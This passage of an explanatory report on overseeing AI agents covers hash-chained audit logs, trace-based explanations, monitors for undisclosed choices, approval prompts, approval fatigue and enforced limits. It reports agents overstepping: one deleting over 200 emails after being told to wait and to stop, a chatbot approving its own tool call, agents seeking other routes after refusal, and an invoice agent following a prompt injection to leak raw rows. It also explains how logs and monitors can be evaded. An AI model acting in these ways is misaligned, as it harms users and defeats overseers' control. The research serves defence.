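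*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), from the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA, gives a good reason for such caution. It advises organisations that train or test highly capable agents to design security controls on the expectation that agents will frequently find and exploit weaknesses. Its ten voluntary practices include collecting and retaining evidence, and securing the monitoring systems themselves.

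A separate recorder still misses any action that bypasses the gateway. For example, an agent that can run its own programs might write one that contacts the airline directly. The log wouldn't show that an entry was missing, though the airline's records might. Bindschaedler and colleagues suggest running the gateway on hardware that can prove it is running the published software without changes. This would make it harder for an operator to switch off the recording secretly, but they haven't built it. If an attacker takes over the recorder's machine, nobody can trust the entries it writes afterwards.

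### How a chain of hashes reveals an alteration

A hash function turns a text of any length into a short number, and even a tiny change to the text produces a different number. In a hash chain, each entry's hash also depends on the previous entry's hash:

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, i, eᵢ)

Here eᵢ is the content of entry i, hᵢ is its hash, and H is the hash function, usually SHA-256. The first entry has no predecessor, so it uses a fixed starting value. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) uses "GENESIS" as this value and pairs the log with a program that recalculates the chain and reports the first mismatch.

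A toy hash function doubles the previous hash and adds the dollar amount in the entry, with a starting hash of 1. In a variation on the flight run, the customer approves a $60 fee but the airline charges $90. The operator later changes the logged approval to $90 to hide the error.

| Entry | True log | True hash | Falsified log | Recalculated hash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fee quoted: $60 | 2 × 1 + 60 = 62 | Fee quoted: $60 | 62 |
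| 2 | Customer approves $60 | 2 × 62 + 60 = 184 | Customer approves $90 | 2 × 62 + 90 = 214 |
| 3 | Airline charges $90 | 2 × 184 + 90 = 458 | Airline charges $90 | 2 × 214 + 90 = 518 |

If the operator changes only the text of entry 2, a checker calculates 214 where the log has 184. If the operator also changes that hash to 214, the mismatch moves to entry 3, which should now have the hash 518 but still has 458. Changing that as well makes the whole chain consistent again. Only someone who already holds a copy of the final hash, 458, can detect the forgery. The operator therefore has to send the latest hash regularly to someone it can't influence, such as an auditor. (A forger could easily find other amounts that give the same toy hashes. SHA-256 is designed to make that infeasible.)

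Bindschaedler and colleagues tested their recorder by tampering with ten positions in a log of 10,000 entries. A simple hash chain caught nine of ten edits and nine of ten deletions, but missed the changes to the last entry because no later hash depended on it. These results apply only to a forger who leaves the later hashes unchanged. One who recalculated them all would have produced a consistent chain at every position. The researchers caught the changes to the last entry by storing a combined hash for each batch of 100 entries. They used a Merkle tree for this, which lets an auditor check one entry using about seven other hashes instead of all 100.

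An operator could also keep two complete, internally consistent logs and show a different one to each side in a dispute. The recorder detected this only when the researchers published the batch hashes on a blockchain, a public ledger that no single company controls. Companies that agree on an auditor in advance can use cheaper methods, such as a trusted timestamping service.

A chain of hashes shows that nobody has altered a log entry since the last outside copy of the hash was made, but the recorder may have written the entry incorrectly.

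### Why running the agent again may not reproduce a run

A saved log contains the same events each time an auditor reads it, but running the agent again can produce different events, partly because of the model's randomness. Even with that randomness switched off, a model on a provider's servers can give slightly different outputs, because the servers process requests in groups and the grouping affects rounding. One different word early in a run can lead to a different tool call later.

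The world also changes between runs, and a day later the 15:40 may be full. Developers can feed the agent the recorded results instead of calling the real tools, but this works only as long as the agent makes the same calls. If the agent looks up the price of the 20:15 this time and didn't in the original run, the log contains no result to give it.

Sometimes the original conditions no longer exist. The provider may have retired the model, or the agent's software may have replaced early events with a condensed version, as Codex does in long runs. A different outcome in a rerun therefore doesn't prove that the log is false, and a matching outcome doesn't prove that it is true or reveal why the first run went as it did.

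### Agent identifiers and current standards

A log entry that names only "the agent" is of little use when thousands of copies are running. An identifier can refer to the product, the company that operates it, a particular run, or the user who delegated the task. If an agent damages a website, the site's owner needs to know which company to contact. If it changes the seat of a user's travelling companion, the companion needs to know who asked for the change.

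When a task passes between companies, the log also has to show how much authority went with it. Bindschaedler and colleagues recommend recording this in a signed token. The plumber's agent could then prove that the letting agency had authorized it to read the access instructions for one flat, and the agency could prove that it had authorized nothing more.

*What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* (Flanagan, 2026) considers how identifying agents affects the people behind them. If an agent gave the same identifier to a pharmacy, a bank and a dating site, the three could combine their records about its user. Using a different identifier for each site would make this harder, but the operator would have to keep a list connecting the identifiers, or nobody could trace the agent after an accident.

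Standards for logging and tracing what agents do are at an early stage. Flanagan reports that agents were a recurring theme at the 127th meeting of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards. The meeting included a session on how to trace agents' delegation and interactions. A draft submitted to the IETF defines a log format with a hash chain and optional signatures, but Bindschaedler and colleagues point out that the format provides no way to disclose only some entries and that nobody has evaluated it.

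In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is doing much of the work. The law firm Pillsbury describes a NIST concept paper on identity and authorisation for software and AI agents, and sessions to collect views from finance, health care and education. In October 2026, NIST published *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), the second article in a series on the subject. None of these documents is a finished standard. The EU's record-keeping duty for high-risk systems doesn't require hash chains.

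### What logging costs in storage and privacy

The flight recorder needs little storage. With all its protections, it used 512 bytes per action, compared with 272 for a plain log, so 100,000 actions would take up about 51 megabytes. Recording an action typically took 48 millionths of a second, compared with 20 for the plain log. Publishing a hash for every 100 actions would cost about $2.30 per 100,000 actions on a low-cost blockchain network, or $6,885 on the main Ethereum blockchain. These figures come mostly from simulated actions with little content. Screenshots and web pages would take far more space, and blockchain fees fluctuate.

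The risk to privacy is more serious. If the letting agency's agent opened the tenants' files, a complete log of its results would contain their bank details, and thieves could steal them from the log as well as from the files.

Bindschaedler and colleagues reduce this risk by encrypting the content of each action with its own key. An operator can then give an auditor the keys to three actions out of a thousand. Tool names and times stay readable, however, and a series of calls to a clinic's booking system can reveal a lot by itself. The method also assumes the operator chooses which keys to hand over. A court that obtained the key for a whole batch could read every action in it.

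Deleting private content from a hash-chained log is difficult because removing an entry breaks the chain. In *aiAuthZ*, each entry's hash covers a digest (a hash) of the content rather than the encrypted content. The operator can therefore erase the content after a set period and keep the entry, and the system records the erasure as a new entry. It is uncertain whether this erasure satisfies data-protection law, partly because anyone who can guess short, predictable content may be able to confirm the guess by calculating its digest.

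### Turning a trace into a report

Even an accurate log can be too long to read, and people who do read agents' records miss many errors. Researchers have therefore tried to generate explanations from them. Fernández-Becerra, González-Santamarta and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Trust in Autonomous Agents*, gave mobile robots a tamper-resistant "black box" and had a language model write explanations from its data. Vineis, Veglianti and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining AI Agents Through Execution Traces*, developed a similar approach for language-model agents, in which ordinary software restricts what the explaining model can claim. It works as follows:

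1. Software converts the trace into a standard sequence of steps, keeping the agent's own text separate from what its tools returned.
2. The method splits the user's goal into requirements that can each be checked separately.
3. At each step, a language model proposes which requirements the agent treated as settled, judging by its next action. It also proposes evidence for each requirement and points to the place in the trace where the evidence appears.
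4. Software discards any proposal that lacks a valid pointer.
5. Software compares the agent's behaviour with the evidence and gives each requirement a label.
6. A language model turns the finished report into a short explanation, without adding anything from outside the report.

The label depends on three yes-or-no values:

γₜ(r) = f(βₜ(r), εₜⁱⁿᵗ(r), εₜᵉˣᵗ(r))

γ is the label for requirement r at step t, and β is whether the agent's next action treated r as settled. The two ε values are whether there was internal evidence, from the agent's own text, and whether there was external evidence, from its surroundings. β and the two ε values are each yes or no, which gives eight combinations. The last four in the table are mismatches.

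| Treated as settled? | Internal evidence? | External evidence? | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Fully grounded |
| Yes | Yes | No | Self grounded |
| Yes | No | Yes | Externally grounded |
| No | No | No | Genuine gap |
| Yes | No | No | Ungrounded |
| No | Yes | No | Missed internal evidence |
| No | No | Yes | Missed external evidence |
| No | Yes | Yes | Missed recognition |

In the flight run, the agent might be required to establish which later flight the customer preferred. The search at o₁ returned three flights, but at a₂ the agent priced only the 15:40, so it treated the preference as settled. No search result contained a preference, and the agent had written nothing about one, so the label is "ungrounded". The explanation could read, "The agent priced only the 15:40, although nothing in the record showed that the customer preferred it."

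However, the method could easily miss this problem. The customer asked only for a later flight on the same date with a checked bag. If the requirements listed only those points, the 15:40 would meet them all and the report would show no mismatch. The mismatch would also disappear if the agent had written "the customer wants to leave as soon as possible" before pricing the flight, because that sentence would count as internal evidence and change the label to "self grounded". An agent can therefore make an unsupported assumption look better by writing it down, so a reader should check the "self grounded" entries too.

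Vineis and colleagues tested the method on 548 traces of agents answering questions, some of which required web searches or calculations. For 32 of these traces, a person also wrote a report, in which each entry covered one requirement at one step. Each generated report's score was the share of these entries it matched exactly. The method averaged 0.816. When the same language model had to fill in the whole report at once, it averaged 0.061, and 74% of its reports scored zero.

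The gap is this large partly because the scoring gave no credit for nearly correct entries. The team also used a small model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, and a stronger one might do much better without help. Still, the comparison used the same model on both sides, so it is good evidence that dividing the work into small, checked steps made the reports more accurate.

People also preferred the resulting explanations to ones that the model wrote directly from the trace. Across four criteria and 26 traces, the method won 80 of 104 comparisons, tied 23 and lost one. The human raters judged 46% of the direct explanations unfaithful to the trace and rated only 22% good overall. A language model acting as judge rated 83% of the same explanations good overall, so a company that relied on an automated judge might not notice that its explanations were poor.

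The study did not test whether the explanations help users catch mistakes. It also covered only question answering, where a wrong step doesn't cancel a booking or send an email.

### Finding choices that users were never shown

Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, tested whether a second model, which they call a monitor, can point out important choices that an agent made without telling the user. Their benchmark, AgentMonBench, covers software engineering and has three subsets of 100 examples each:

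- In SpecGAP, the researchers deleted several conditions from a project's requirements but left the code unchanged. The monitor has to find behaviour in the code that the requirements no longer mention, such as how a test scores unanswered questions.
- In SilentSwap, they changed five behaviours in the code so that it contradicted the requirements but still passed the existing tests. The monitor has to find the changes.
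- In FeedbackTrace, they took real sessions with coding agents and cut each one off just before the user objected to something. The monitor has to identify the decision behind the objection.

The team also compared giving the monitor the original evidence with giving it an organised version. To organise the evidence, software grouped related items, such as a request, the agent's action and the result, then linked the groups and kept pointers to the sources. The scores below, which range from 0 to 1, are for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

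| Subset | What the score measures | Original material | Organised evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpecGAP | Identifying the missing conditions | 0.456 | 0.505 |
| SpecGAP | Finding the relevant code | 0.501 | 0.569 |
| SilentSwap | Understanding what changed | 0.598 | 0.598 |
| SilentSwap | Finding the changed lines | 0.464 | 0.671 |
| FeedbackTrace | Identifying the decision to check | 0.480 | 0.493 |
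| FeedbackTrace | Citing at least one correct piece of evidence | 0.550 | 0.610 |

The rise from 0.456 to 0.505 is in F1, a score that combines precision P, the share of the monitor's findings that are correct, with recall R, the share of missing conditions that it finds:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Organising the evidence improved GPT-5.6 Sol's ability to find the right place much more than its ability to interpret what was there. On real sessions, none of the eight models scored above 0.518 for identifying the decision to check, though newer models may do better.

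More complete logs wouldn't have prevented most of the failures. When three monitors were given organised evidence, they had the relevant code in about three-quarters of their failures on SpecGAP. The figures were similar for failures to locate a change in SilentSwap.

Every example in the main test contained something for the monitor to find, so these scores don't measure how often it would raise a false alarm. In a separate test, half of the examples contained nothing that the user needed to know. On real sessions, GLM-5.3 with organised evidence flagged 54% of those that needed a warning and 16% of those that didn't. GPT-5.6 Luna, a smaller relative of Sol, flagged 94% of those that needed a warning and 84% of those that didn't, so its flags were little help in telling the two apart.

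Even GLM-5.3's rate could be a problem if important hidden choices are uncommon. If 10 of every 100 sessions contained such a choice, GLM-5.3 would flag about 20 sessions, and only about five of those warnings would be justified. A user might accept that for an expensive research project but would probably start ignoring the warnings in everyday work.

The team also added this kind of review to Codex and tried it on five tasks adapted from known problems. In one task, Codex had to choose the "best-performing" setting for a classifier without being told whether accuracy or recall mattered more. Without the review, it chose a setting that raised accuracy from 0.70 to 0.80 but cut recall from 1.00 to 0.33, and explained its assumption only afterwards. With the review, it asked the user first. The results show that the review can work, but the researchers ran each task only once with it and once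 without, which is too few runs to measure how often it works.

### Locating the step that caused a failure

Agents correct some of their mistakes, so a developer examining a failed run needs to find the step at which a different action would have led to success. Vineis and colleagues cite TRAIL, a 2025 benchmark of traces in which people marked the errors. The leading models of the time were unreliable at identifying and diagnosing the failures in these traces. Vineis and colleagues also cite a more recent method that builds a graph of causes and effects from the log, then searches it for the root cause of the failure.

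Software can locate some failures more reliably if someone has specified what the agent must find out before each action. *From Evidence to Action* (Lin, Cao and colleagues, 2026) does this for tasks such as refunding a duplicate charge. Before refunding the charge, the agent must look it up and confirm that it is a duplicate and that the customer is eligible. If the agent looks up a different charge for the same amount, the refund counts as unsupported, even if it happens to be correct.

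The study tested five models, each in two harnesses. The best combination, Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code, was right 97.7% of the time when it only had to judge whether a proposed action should go ahead, but succeeded in only 60.3% of cases when it had to investigate and then carry out a single action itself. Across the models, agents often failed because they stopped investigating too early or acted before they had the necessary evidence. Once they had the evidence, they usually carried out a single action correctly.

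This approach suits refunds, where a company can write down the conditions in advance. It is harder to apply to a request for a good flight, because nobody has specified what the agent needs to know about the customer's preferences.

Lin and colleagues also point out that a trace shows what information was available and what the agent did, but not what the model relied on. A reliable log of the flight run could prove that the customer agreed before the agent changed the booking, but it couldn't prove that the order of the list led the agent to choose the 15:40. A developer could test that by reversing the list and repeating a₂, unless the operator had kept only a hash of the prompt or the provider had retired the model.

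## Asking the user to confirm actions

With action confirmation, an agent has to pause and get a person's approval before it takes certain actions. This can prevent a mistake such as deleting the wrong files, which someone reading a log would discover only afterwards, when the files may be gone. It protects the user only if the person would refuse a harmful action, and several recent experiments have tested whether people do.

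### What triggers a request, what it shows and what it covers

In its manual mode, Claude Code asks the user before running a command or changing a file, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. In other products, confirmation depends more on an action's consequences. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that OpenAI's Operator asks for confirmation before actions with real-world consequences, requires the user to watch while it works on sensitive sites such as email, and declines some high-risk tasks.

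Software outside the model has to enforce the pause for confirmation. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a safety researcher who told an agent to "confirm before acting". The agent started deleting messages from her real inbox and carried on when she told it to stop. Her instruction was only text in the prompt, which the model could fail to follow. A permission system instead holds the tool call until someone approves it.

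Users can still be wrong about when such a system will ask. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) reviewed 21 proposed systems and tested five commercial agents. Claude's chatbot sometimes approved a tool call itself despite a setting called "Needs approval". In one test it created an email draft without asking, then said it had inferred permission from the request. ChatGPT's agent mode, which works in a remote browser, gave users no way to set permissions and could open Gmail freely.

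Many approval requests give the user too little information to make a decision. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) found that most approval requests in real products show a raw command on a single line, and that some contain only the question "Allow this action?" Even a short command can have effects that are not clear from its text. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine but runs whatever code is in the script.

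The software also has to bind each approval to a specific action. If a user agrees to send one file to one person, the approval shouldn't count if the agent then swaps the file or adds a recipient. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Securing Computer-Use Agents* that conditions can change between the check and the action, even if the delay is short. For example, a price might rise while the user is reading the request.

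"Always allow" covers future calls that the user hasn't seen. *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) tested a version that limited each such approval to a stated boundary, whereas the ordinary version gave the agent unrestricted use of the tool. A refusal may cover less than the user expects. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), an interview study of software practitioners, notes that agents are designed to look for another route after a refusal. Someone who refuses one delete command may soon face a different command with the same result.

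### Approving a plan and approving an action

An agent can also ask the user to approve its whole plan before it starts. A plan shows the agent's intended approach, while an action request shows the details of one step. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that someone who approves a high-level plan can't catch a mistake in the details of a later call. In the flight run, a customer could reasonably have approved the plan without learning that the agent would price only the 15:40 flight.

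Anthropic reported in August 2026 that Claude Code users approved 97% of requests for individual actions but rejected 39% of plans. The company interprets the 97% approval rate as a sign that many people approve requests without reading them.

That may be true, but the approval rate alone doesn't show it. If only one command in 1,000 is dangerous, a reviewer who refuses only the dangerous ones will approve 99.9% of commands. The 39% is also ambiguous, because a user might reject a plan that contains a mistake or one that does the job differently than they would like. It suggests that people read plans and have opinions about them, but not that they are good at finding faults.

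In *Plan-Then-Execute*, He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025) studied 248 people using an assistant that ran on GPT-3.5-turbo. The assistant wrote a plan for each of six everyday tasks, such as booking a flight or paying off a credit card, then carried it out in a simulation. Some participants could edit the plan, some could check and correct each action, some could do both and some could do neither. Every participant said whether they trusted the plan to give a correct outcome. The researchers counted this judgment as well placed if the participant trusted a plan with the top quality rating or distrusted any other plan.

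On average, involvement in planning made no difference to how often people's trust was well placed. The rate was 51% among people who could change nothing and 50% in each of the other groups. In one task, the user wanted to make two currency transactions, but the plan put both into a single step and the software could perform only one action per step, so the plan never worked without edits. Even so, 89% of the people who could change nothing trusted it, as did 80% of those who could only correct actions.

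The scoring makes people look somewhat worse than they were. The credit card plan received a middling rating, so trusting it counted as a mistake, but the assistant completed that task correctly 78% of the time without help. The currency task is better evidence because its plan plausibly covered the request but always failed.

Editing the plan had mixed effects. It raised the success rate on the currency task from zero to between 10% and 13%. But on the alarm task, where the assistant's plan was already perfect, success fell from 95% to 75% when people could edit only the plan. Checking individual actions helped most on the Japan trip task, where the assistant's plan was fine but it tended to pick an itinerary that didn't match the request. Success on that task rose from 6% to 23% when people could correct the assistant's actions.

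GPT-3.5-turbo is several generations old, and current models write much better plans. That should reduce the number of bad plans, but it could also make the remaining ones harder to spot.

### The test with 1,053 paid testers

Researchers can measure how often people approve dangerous actions only if they know which actions are dangerous. Anthropic ran a controlled study that met this requirement, with 1,053 paid professional testers hired through a research vendor. The testers used Claude Code in an environment built for the study. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission request, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did not run the command, because only the displayed text had changed.

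The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%). Anthropic's automated check, in which a model screens each command, blocked 937 of the same commands (89.0%). Anthropic also reports that the check blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, while testers blocked only six that the check allowed. The remaining numbers follow by subtraction:

| | Check blocked it | Check allowed it | Total |
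|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Together, the testers and the check caught 943 dangerous commands, or 89.6%, and missed 110. Adding a person to the check raised detection by about half a percentage point.

A second reviewer is most useful when they notice what the first one misses. Here, testers blocked 15% of the commands that the check caught (137 of 937) but only 5% of those it missed (6 of 116). At their overall rate of 13.6%, they would have blocked about 16 of the 116. The commands that the check missed seem to have been harder for people to spot too.

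The testers reviewed every request themselves, however, so the 89.6% does not measure how well people and the check work together. Someone who saw only the few commands the check could not clearly classify might read them more carefully, or might assume the check had already dealt with any danger.

The setting was also artificial. The testers weren't working on their own projects and had nothing to lose, so they were probably less attentive than a developer who might lose a week's work. On the other hand, they knew that someone was evaluating them, though not for what. The commands were also "clearly dangerous", while a real agent's harmful command may look like a natural part of the task.

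Anthropic tested its own product and published the results when it announced that the check would become the default for many users. It did not report how many safe commands the check blocked in this study, which is a serious omission because a check that blocked everything would have scored 100%. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about coding agents, accepted on his weblog in August 2026 that asking people to click "OK" every few steps won't keep them safe. But he pointed out that the check still missed 11% of the commands it should have blocked, and he wanted more independent confirmation of Anthropic's related claims about prompt injection.

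These weaknesses cast more doubt on the figure for the check than on the conclusion about people. Even if developers were three times as alert on their own projects as these testers, they would still approve most of the dangerous commands.

### Approval fatigue

Approval fatigue is the loss of attention that comes from having to approve many requests. In Anthropic's study, testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more requests. The check's blocking rate didn't change.

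Fatigue is the most obvious explanation, but the testers who reached 50 requests may also have been hastier than the others, since someone who clicks "approve" without reading gets through more requests. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to randomly assign the position of the dangerous command and compare people whose sessions were equally long.

Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code that agents submitted to public software projects. Reviewers approved 27.9% of submissions in the first tenth of their reviews and 42.4% in the last tenth, while their comments fell from 1.01 to 0.79 per review. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over that time, so reviewers weren't becoming more lenient in general.

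Yu and colleagues think habituation fits this pattern best, mainly because comments fell as approvals rose. But reviewers also have less to comment on when the code is good enough to approve. The agents received updates during the study, and the researchers did not measure code quality directly, so they acknowledge that the reviewers may have been right to approve more. Even at the end, reviewers approved fewer than half of the submissions, far below 97%.

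Many people respond to repeated requests by turning them off. According to Anthropic, 62% of Claude Code users have used the mode that skips all permission requests or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. In *Options, Not Clicks*, 13 of 16 participants said they used "Always Allow" just to get rid of requests, and only three said they read them carefully. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* analysed 290 reports of agents mishandling files. In 80 of them, the user had let the agent act without asking.

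*Let the Agent Do It?* warns developers not to treat repeated approval as a sign of what the user wants. People may approve out of habit or because they need to get on with their work. If a product infers from those approvals that the user is happy for the agent to delete files, it gives the agent permanent permission because the user was tired of being asked.

Asking users to confirm fewer actions doesn't necessarily improve their decisions. Yan had people without software backgrounds supervise an agent that proposed 18 actions over a simulated day, seven of them beyond its assigned task. The 34 participants who had to decide on every action blocked 59.6% of the actions that went beyond the task. They approved an unrequested call to the airport 88% of the time, but a public post about the user's trip only 21% of the time.

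Another 35 participants first set rules for four kinds of action and mostly chose "ask". They received an average of 10.9 confirmation requests instead of 18, but they approved 67% of those for the seven unrequested actions, compared with 40% in the first group. Selection may explain part of the gap, since people who had chosen "never" for a kind of action saw no requests about it. But it can't explain much of the difference on the public post, because 31 of the 35 still had to decide on it, and 48% of them approved it.

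Yan's first group did far better than Anthropic's testers, but the studies differ in too many ways to say why. Yan's participants made only 18 decisions, read plain descriptions of what each action would do, and saw an unwanted action in more than a third of requests. Anthropic's testers saw a single dangerous command in a session of mostly technical requests.

Users can also miss defects when they are paying attention. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 participants oversaw agents whose work sometimes contained a hidden defect. They kept running tests and inspecting outputs, but often missed the tests and outputs that would have revealed the defect. Their confidence was about the same whether or not a defect was easy to find.

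### When every step is permitted but the result is not

Sometimes a careful person can't see the danger in a request because the danger comes from earlier steps. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) calls this a cumulative authorization failure and illustrates it with invoices.

An agent is reconciling a company's supplier invoices. The user wants the results sent to an outside auditor, but with "summary totals only". One of the documents, a vendor's note, contains a prompt injection. The agent follows the hidden instruction and copies the raw invoice rows into `report.csv`, then asks for permission to send that file to the auditor.

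The user has allowed the agent to send email, the auditor is an approved recipient and the file name is unremarkable, so the user has no apparent reason to refuse. Sending the file is forbidden only because of its contents, which the agent added several steps earlier. Asking the user to confirm each step might not help, because copying rows into a local file also looks harmless.

Hossain and colleagues designed an approval screen, the Cumulative Consent Ledger, to make this connection visible. It relies on software that records the agent's tool calls and keeps track of where each file came from. If the agent writes a new file z′ after reading the sources z₁ to zₖ, then:

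L(z′) ⊇ L(z₁) ∪ … ∪ L(zₖ)

L is a file's lineage, meaning everything it may derive from. In the formula, the new file's lineage includes the lineage of every source the agent used, even those it copied nothing from. This is deliberately cautious, so that sensitive origins stay in the record.

In the invoice case, a proper summary also derives from the raw rows, so the software can't judge the action by lineage alone. It has to check what the agent did with the rows and whether the record supports the claim that the file contains only totals. It then labels the action as allowed, as a violation or, if the record is incomplete, as unknown.

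The screen quotes the user's original restriction and shows the exact file and recipient. Above the approval buttons, it displays a statement such as "The attachment was built from raw invoice rows", with links to the events that support it. In the experiment, the screen didn't show the software's verdict, so participants had to compare this statement with the restriction themselves.

### Testing the Cumulative Consent Ledger

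Hossain and colleagues divided 80 volunteers among four approval screens. Each person made 12 decisions, half of them about unsafe requests, for a total of 960. Two of the screens, the full log and the ledger, contained the same facts, so comparing them isolates the effect of organising the information.

| Screen | What it showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
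|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | A short description | 66 of 120 (55.0%) | 110 of 120 (91.7%) | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact action | The description and the call's exact arguments | 52 of 120 (43.3%) | 108 of 120 (90.0%) | 23.4 seconds |
| Full log | Also the user's restriction and all events in time order | 39 of 120 (32.5%) | 105 of 120 (87.5%) | 38.6 seconds |
| Ledger | The same facts as the log, organised around the consequence | 29 of 120 (24.2%) | 103 of 120 (85.8%) | 33.2 seconds |

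Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. Unsafe approvals were 22.5 percentage points lower with the full log than with the ordinary prompt, and another 8.3 points lower with the ledger. After adjusting for differences between people and scenarios, the researchers estimated that the ledger reduced unsafe approvals by 7.9 points compared with the log, with a 95% credible interval from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase. The ledger probably helps, but 20 people per screen is too few to rule out that it makes no difference.

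People took about twice as long with the ledger as with the ordinary prompt, and they refused more legitimate requests. The ledger also offered no advantage over the log when a violation depended on a chain of several steps; people approved 7 of 30 such unsafe requests with either one. A single sentence may be too short to explain a file that has passed through several versions.

The researchers assumed that the statement on the screen was correct. In a separate test without participants, the software flagged 107 of 120 violations, missed seven and returned "unknown" for six. It did worse when part of the record was missing. The researchers haven't yet tested whether people notice when the ledger is wrong, and a confident but false statement could mislead people more than an ordinary prompt.

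Half of the requests in this study were unsafe, which probably made people more suspicious than they would be at work. The 24.2% may therefore be too optimistic for settings where nearly every request is harmless.

### When a confirmation is worth its cost

A request for confirmation is worth making if the harm it is likely to prevent exceeds the cost of asking:

p × d × L > c + (1 − p) × r × w

Here p is the chance that the proposed action is harmful, d is the chance that the person refuses a harmful action, and L is the loss if it goes ahead. The value of the person's time is c, the chance that they refuse a harmless action is r, and the loss from that mistake is w.

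Suppose one action in 1,000 is harmful and each decision takes 12 seconds of a developer's time, which costs $0.20 at $60 an hour. Leaving aside wrongful refusals for now, if the developer catches 17% of harmful actions, as Anthropic's testers did early in a session, asking is worth the cost when a harmful action would cause a loss of more than about $1,200 (0.20 / (0.001 × 0.17)). If the developer catches only 5%, as the testers did later, the threshold rises to $4,000.

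Frequent requests therefore cost more than the time they take. Suppose an agent asks 50 trivial questions before it proposes to delete records worth $50,000. Answering them takes $10 worth of the user's time. If one such deletion in 1,000 is harmful, and the questions lower the user's chance of catching it from 17% to 5%, they also reduce the expected value of asking about the deletion by $6 (0.001 × 0.12 × $50,000). A designer who judges each question separately will overlook this second cost.

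Reversibility affects L. If the developer can restore an overwritten file in two minutes, the loss is about $2 and asking first is a waste of time. For the deleted records, asking is worthwhile even late in a session. But an action is reversible in practice only if somebody notices the mistake while they can still undo it. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests that approval requests should show whether the user can recover from the action, which would help people decide which requests to check most carefully.

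The evidence on the screen affects d, c and r. Compared with the ordinary prompt, the ledger raised the share of unsafe requests that people refused from 45.0% to 75.8%, but it also took 16.9 seconds longer and increased wrongful refusals from 8.3% to 14.2%. Assuming the same wage, the same one-in-1,000 risk, and a minute lost to each wrongful refusal, the ledger is worth the extra time if the possible loss is above about $1,100. The exact threshold means little because these rates come from an experiment full of unsafe requests. Still, the results suggest that a short prompt may be enough for small purchases and that the longer screen is worth using for a bank transfer.

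Confirmation can also save time when the agent makes ordinary mistakes that are harmless but tedious to fix. Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *When Should Users Check?*, worked out how often an agent should stop for this purpose. In a simplified version of their model, the expected time for checking and repairing a stretch of n steps is:

T(n) = t_confirm + Σₘ pᵐ⁻¹(1 − p) × [m × t_diagnose + t_correct + (n − m + 1) × t_redo]

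In this formula, p is the chance that a single step is right, so pᵐ⁻¹(1 − p) is the chance that the first mistake occurs at step m. The person then looks through m steps to find it and explains the correction, and the agent redoes everything from there to the end of the stretch. Longer stretches need fewer checks, but each mistake takes longer to fix. The full model finds the combination of stopping points with the lowest expected time.

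In a test with 48 people, the average time was 229 seconds with checks at the recommended points and 265 seconds with a single check at the end. The recommended checks cut the time by about 29% when the mistake came early but added 4.5% when it came late. However, every run contained a mistake, and without one the extra checks would only have added time.

The benefit therefore depends on how reliable the agent is. Zhou and colleagues assumed that each of eight steps in a shopping task had an 87.5% chance of being right, so the whole task had a 34% chance of success. At 99.5% per step, that chance would be 96%, and a single check at the end would usually be enough. Their model also assumes that people recognise a mistake whenever the agent stops, though participants in their preliminary study missed an existing error in 5 of 40 trials. Because the model counts only time, Zhou and colleagues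 suggest that future versions include mandatory checks before high-stakes actions, however accurate the agent is.

In the flight run, the agent asked for approval only once, before it changed the booking, so approval fatigue wasn't a problem. But the request lacked the evidence the customer needed to make a real choice. One more sentence would have provided it: "There are also flights at 18:05 and 20:15, but I haven't checked what they would cost."

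## Limiting what an agent may do on its own

Under constrained autonomy, an agent acts without asking, but only within limits that other software enforces. For example, a traveller might let an agent make any booking change that costs less than $100, and have the software refuse any that costs more. Unlike confirmation, this doesn't depend on a person staying alert. But someone has to set the limits before they know what the agent will try to do.

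### An instruction and an enforced limit

In February 2026, Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, connected an open-source agent called OpenClaw to her inbox. She asked it to suggest messages to archive or delete, and told it "don't action until I tell you to". According to TechBriefly (2026), the agent had performed well for weeks on a low-stakes test inbox, but it deleted more than 200 emails from her main inbox without confirmation. Yue couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to her computer. Krebs on Security (2026) mentions screenshots of the messages in which she ordered it to stop.

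Yue called this a "rookie mistake" (Ahmed, 2026, *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'*). She believes the larger inbox triggered compaction, in which the software replaces a long history with a shorter one (Slashdot, *Meta AI Security Researcher Said an OpenClaw Agent Ran Amok*). If the shorter history left out her instruction, the model could not have followed it.

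The notation for the flight run shows why an instruction is weaker than a limit. An instruction is part of the state sₜ, from which the model's rule π picks the next action aₜ. The instruction can make a deletion less likely but can't rule one out, and it stops working if an update drops it from the state. An enforced limit applies after the model has chosen:

the software runs aₜ only if aₜ ∈ P

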